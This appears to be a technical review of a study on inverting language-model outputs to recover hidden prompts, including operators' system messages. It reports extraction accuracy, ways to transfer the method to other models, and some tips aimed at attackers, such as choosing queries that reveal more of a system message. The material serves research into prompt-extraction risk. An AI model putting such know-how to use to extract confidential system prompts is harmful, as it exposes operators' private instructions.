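A reply often repeats its prompt, though it may not do so right away. In one example, the hidden prompt was "Tell me about a time you felt afraid", and Llama 2 Chat answered that it was just an AI without personal experiences or emotions, including fear. The inverter could recover "afraid" only once the reply had reached "fear". The clue for "felt" was less direct, since that word became recoverable when the reply reached "have".

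Nazir and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this echoing. The echoing is more literal in base models, which fits the base model's much higher score on Anthropic HH.

Echoing could also explain the jump on Alpaca Code from 23.4% to 56.7% when the same trained inverter got 32 steps instead of 16. One prompt in this collection asks for a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array. Llama 2 Chat begins its reply by agreeing and restating the task in almost the same words. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the first 16 steps end just before the last two words of this restatement, "an array", and 32 steps cover all of it. When a message in Anthropic HH leads to a refusal, the reply has no such restatement, and there the extra steps added only 3.3 points.

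It is less obvious why an inverter trained on 16 steps can use 32 at all. Nazir and colleagues point to T5, which learned to process longer sequences before they adapted it. Because T5 uses relative positions, position 30 is also not entirely new to it. The benefit levels off as the replies get longer, and an inverter trained on a single step gains nothing from more. That inverter never had to combine evidence from several positions during training. (The paper's abstract puts the improvement from 16 to 32 steps at 5 to 27 points, but its exact-match results for Llama 2 Chat range from 3 to 33.)

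When both inverters read 32 steps at test time, training on 32 steps instead of 16 raised exact match by only 1.6 points on familiar prompts, 2.9 on coding prompts and 2.0 on Anthropic HH. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance. Training on 16 steps halves the space needed for the recorded outputs, which is useful when storage is limited.

The probabilities seem to add a lot to the text of the reply, even though the text contains the same echoing. The text inverter that Morris and colleagues trained on single replies from Llama 2 Chat recovered no prompts exactly, while the multi-step inverter, which also started from T5-base, recovered 40.5% from the first 16 steps of one reply.

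The comparison with output2prompt is harder to interpret because that inverter was trained on only about 1% as many prompts, so some of the multi-step inverter's lead could come from the additional training. Nazir and colleagues did not train a text-only inverter on the same greedy replies and the full set of prompts, a test that would separate the effect of the additional training from that of the different input.

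### System messages

Hidden instructions from an operator are the main practical target, and the inverter does much worse on them. Nazir and colleagues tested it on two collections of system messages. Awesome is a public list of prompts that assign ChatGPT a role, and Store contains prompts from customised versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's GPT Store. The inverter had trained on 32 generation steps of Instructions-2M and read 64 steps of the reply to "Who are you?"

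| Inverter | Target | Awesome, BLEU | Awesome, token F1 | Store, BLEU | Store, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output2prompt | Llama 2 Chat | 2.7 ± 0.3 | 25.3 ± 0.8 | 6.3 ± 0.7 | 32.2 ± 1.8 |
| Multi-step | Llama 2 Chat | 7.7 ± 0.9 | 38.3 ± 1.3 | 10.8 ± 2.1 | 34.1 ± 2.4 |
| Output2prompt, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 | not given | 47.9 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 1.2 | 36.3 ± 2.6 |
| Multi-step, fine-tuned | Llama 2 Chat | not given | 50.7 ± 1.3 | 16.4 ± 2.7 | 43.7 ± 2.9 |

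The BLEU scores of 7.7 and 10.8 are far below the 79.4 on familiar prompts. Nazir and colleagues think the scores are low because chat models learn not to reveal their system messages. That is plausible, but prompt length could matter just as much. The 2023 inverter was trained on prompts of at most 64 tokens, and Nazir and colleagues generally follow its settings. If their inverter also learned to stop by 64 tokens, it could not reproduce a longer system message in full, even with perfect information.

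This would greatly lower the scores. When the recovered text is shorter than the true one, BLEU multiplies its result by exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of tokens in the recovered text and r the number in the true text. A flawless copy of the first 64 tokens of a 200-token system message would score a BLEU of 12 and a token F1 of 48%. Reporting scores by prompt length would show whether this is the problem.

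A reply to "Who are you?" also reveals only part of the system message. It may restate the assistant's role but is unlikely to mention a rule about refunds or a required output format. Output2prompt used four different requests that produced 64 sentences, including examples of questions to ask the assistant and situations in which to use it. Nazir and colleagues used one simple question so that differences in the output would come from the system message. An attacker could choose questions that reveal more of the message.

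Fine-tuning on 50 examples from each collection helped considerably, raising token F1 on Awesome by more than 12 points. The researchers froze the decoder and trained only the encoder's attention layers, to let the network adapt without memorising such a small set. The test sets are small, with 103 messages for Awesome and 29 for Store.

The fine-tuned inverters had different target models, so the last two rows of the table don't show which method is better. Their token F1 scores on Awesome are also too close to rule out chance. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because their inverters share a target model. In token F1, the multi-step inverter is clearly ahead on Awesome and roughly level on Store.

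The paper reports that fine-tuning took about ten hours on one A6000. One hundred passes over 50 examples is only 5,000 training examples, counting repeats, which would take about a minute at the speed of the main training run. Most of the ten hours must have gone to something else, so training time should not deter anyone from adapting an inverter this way.

Training on many more system messages may not be enough to recover their exact wording. Ye and colleagues trained output2prompt on 15,000 synthetic system prompts and gave it replies to eight different queries for each test prompt. It reached a BLEU of 21.25 but recovered no prompt exactly. They did not test the multi-step inverter, so probabilities from several steps might do better with the same training.

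### Moving to another target model

An inverter that worked on new target models without retraining would avoid the most demanding part of attacking a closed service, which is collecting the training data. Recording 16 compressed steps for 2.33 million prompts takes about 157 billion log-probabilities. These are easy to collect from a private copy of an open model, but collecting them from a closed service through logit bias is infeasible.

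Neither kind of probability-based inverter transfers well to a new model. Each cell in the table gives the inverter's token F1 on the model it was trained for, followed by its score on the new model. All the inverters were trained for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The multi-step inverter was trained and tested on 16 steps.

| Inverter | New target | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
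|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, base | Llama 2 13B | 77.7 → 54.9 | 76.3 → 48.4 | 56.2 → 44.3 |
| Single-step, base | Llama 2 70B | 77.7 → 53.0 | 76.3 → 52.1 | 56.2 → 44.8 |
| Single-step, chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | 75.8 → 43.6 | 76.6 → 37.3 | 55.6 → 32.5 |
| Single-step, chat | Llama 2 70B Chat | 75.8 → 43.1 | 76.6 → 36.5 | 55.6 → 32.2 |
| Multi-step, chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | 84.2 → 47.4 | 82.9 → 48.0 | 57.8 → 23.8 |
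| Multi-step, chat | Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.2 → 37.7 | 82.9 → 43.1 | 57.8 → 19.1 |
| Output2prompt, chat | Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.5 → 61.0 | 80.3 → 69.9 | 42.7 → 35.9 |

After transfer, scores are highest on Instructions-2M in every case, although Morris and colleagues, who describe the transfer results as reasonable, say that code works best. For the chat models, scores drop most on code, by about 40 points. Transfer works better for the base models, perhaps because they all learned to predict text, while each chat model's extra training changed its probabilities differently. Transfer is no harder for the 70-billion-parameter models than for the 13-billion-parameter ones, so most of the drop comes from changing the model at all.

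The single-step inverter can be transferred only between models with the same vocabulary, because each position in its input stands for a particular token. Nazir and colleagues get around this by converting the new model's output into a form that the original model could have produced. They take the rows of the original model's W for the tokens that both vocabularies contain, then use least squares to find the hidden state x for which these rows best reproduce the new model's log-probabilities. From x they calculate a log-probability vector for the original vocabulary, compress it as usual and give it to the inverter.

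This requires the two models to share more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. Llama 2 shares 24,184 tokens with Mistral, 13,324 with GPT-4o and 9,651 with Llama 3, all well above the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The attacker needs the original model's output matrix but not the new model's.

The formula printed in the paper may be flawed. It fits x to the log-probabilities, which include the shared term log Z, but multiplying x by W gives logits without that term. In the four-token example, translating the model's output back into its own hidden state should return (1, 2), but the printed formula gives about (−1.29, −0.29). Subtracting a shared token's log-probability on both sides first would give the right answer. A hidden state with thousands of dimensions may absorb most of the constant, and the code may already correct for it. If the code does not, the published transfer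 scores could be lower than the method can achieve.

Even a correct fit can't reproduce all of Llama 2 13B's outputs from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, because that model's hidden state has 5,120. Two models may also assign different probabilities after the same prompt, so a translated vector could lead to the wrong prompt even if it closely matches the new model's output.

Output2prompt loses between 7 and 19 points of accuracy on Mistral, while the multi-step inverter loses between 39 and 47. Nazir and colleagues suggest that their inverter learns features specific to one target model, which help on that model and hurt on others. Text contains less information than probabilities, so a text-only inverter has to rely on more general clues. For example, two models that answer a question about streaming services will both mention streaming services, even if their probabilities are very different.

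An inverter that reads only text may still recover less of a prompt's exact wording when applied to a different model. Suhail and colleagues trained their text-only inverter on replies from Qwen3-0.6B and applied it to replies from GPT-4o. It recovered far fewer tokens exactly than it did from Qwen's replies, although the recovered prompts stayed close to the originals in meaning. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in architecture and in how the two models split text into tokens.
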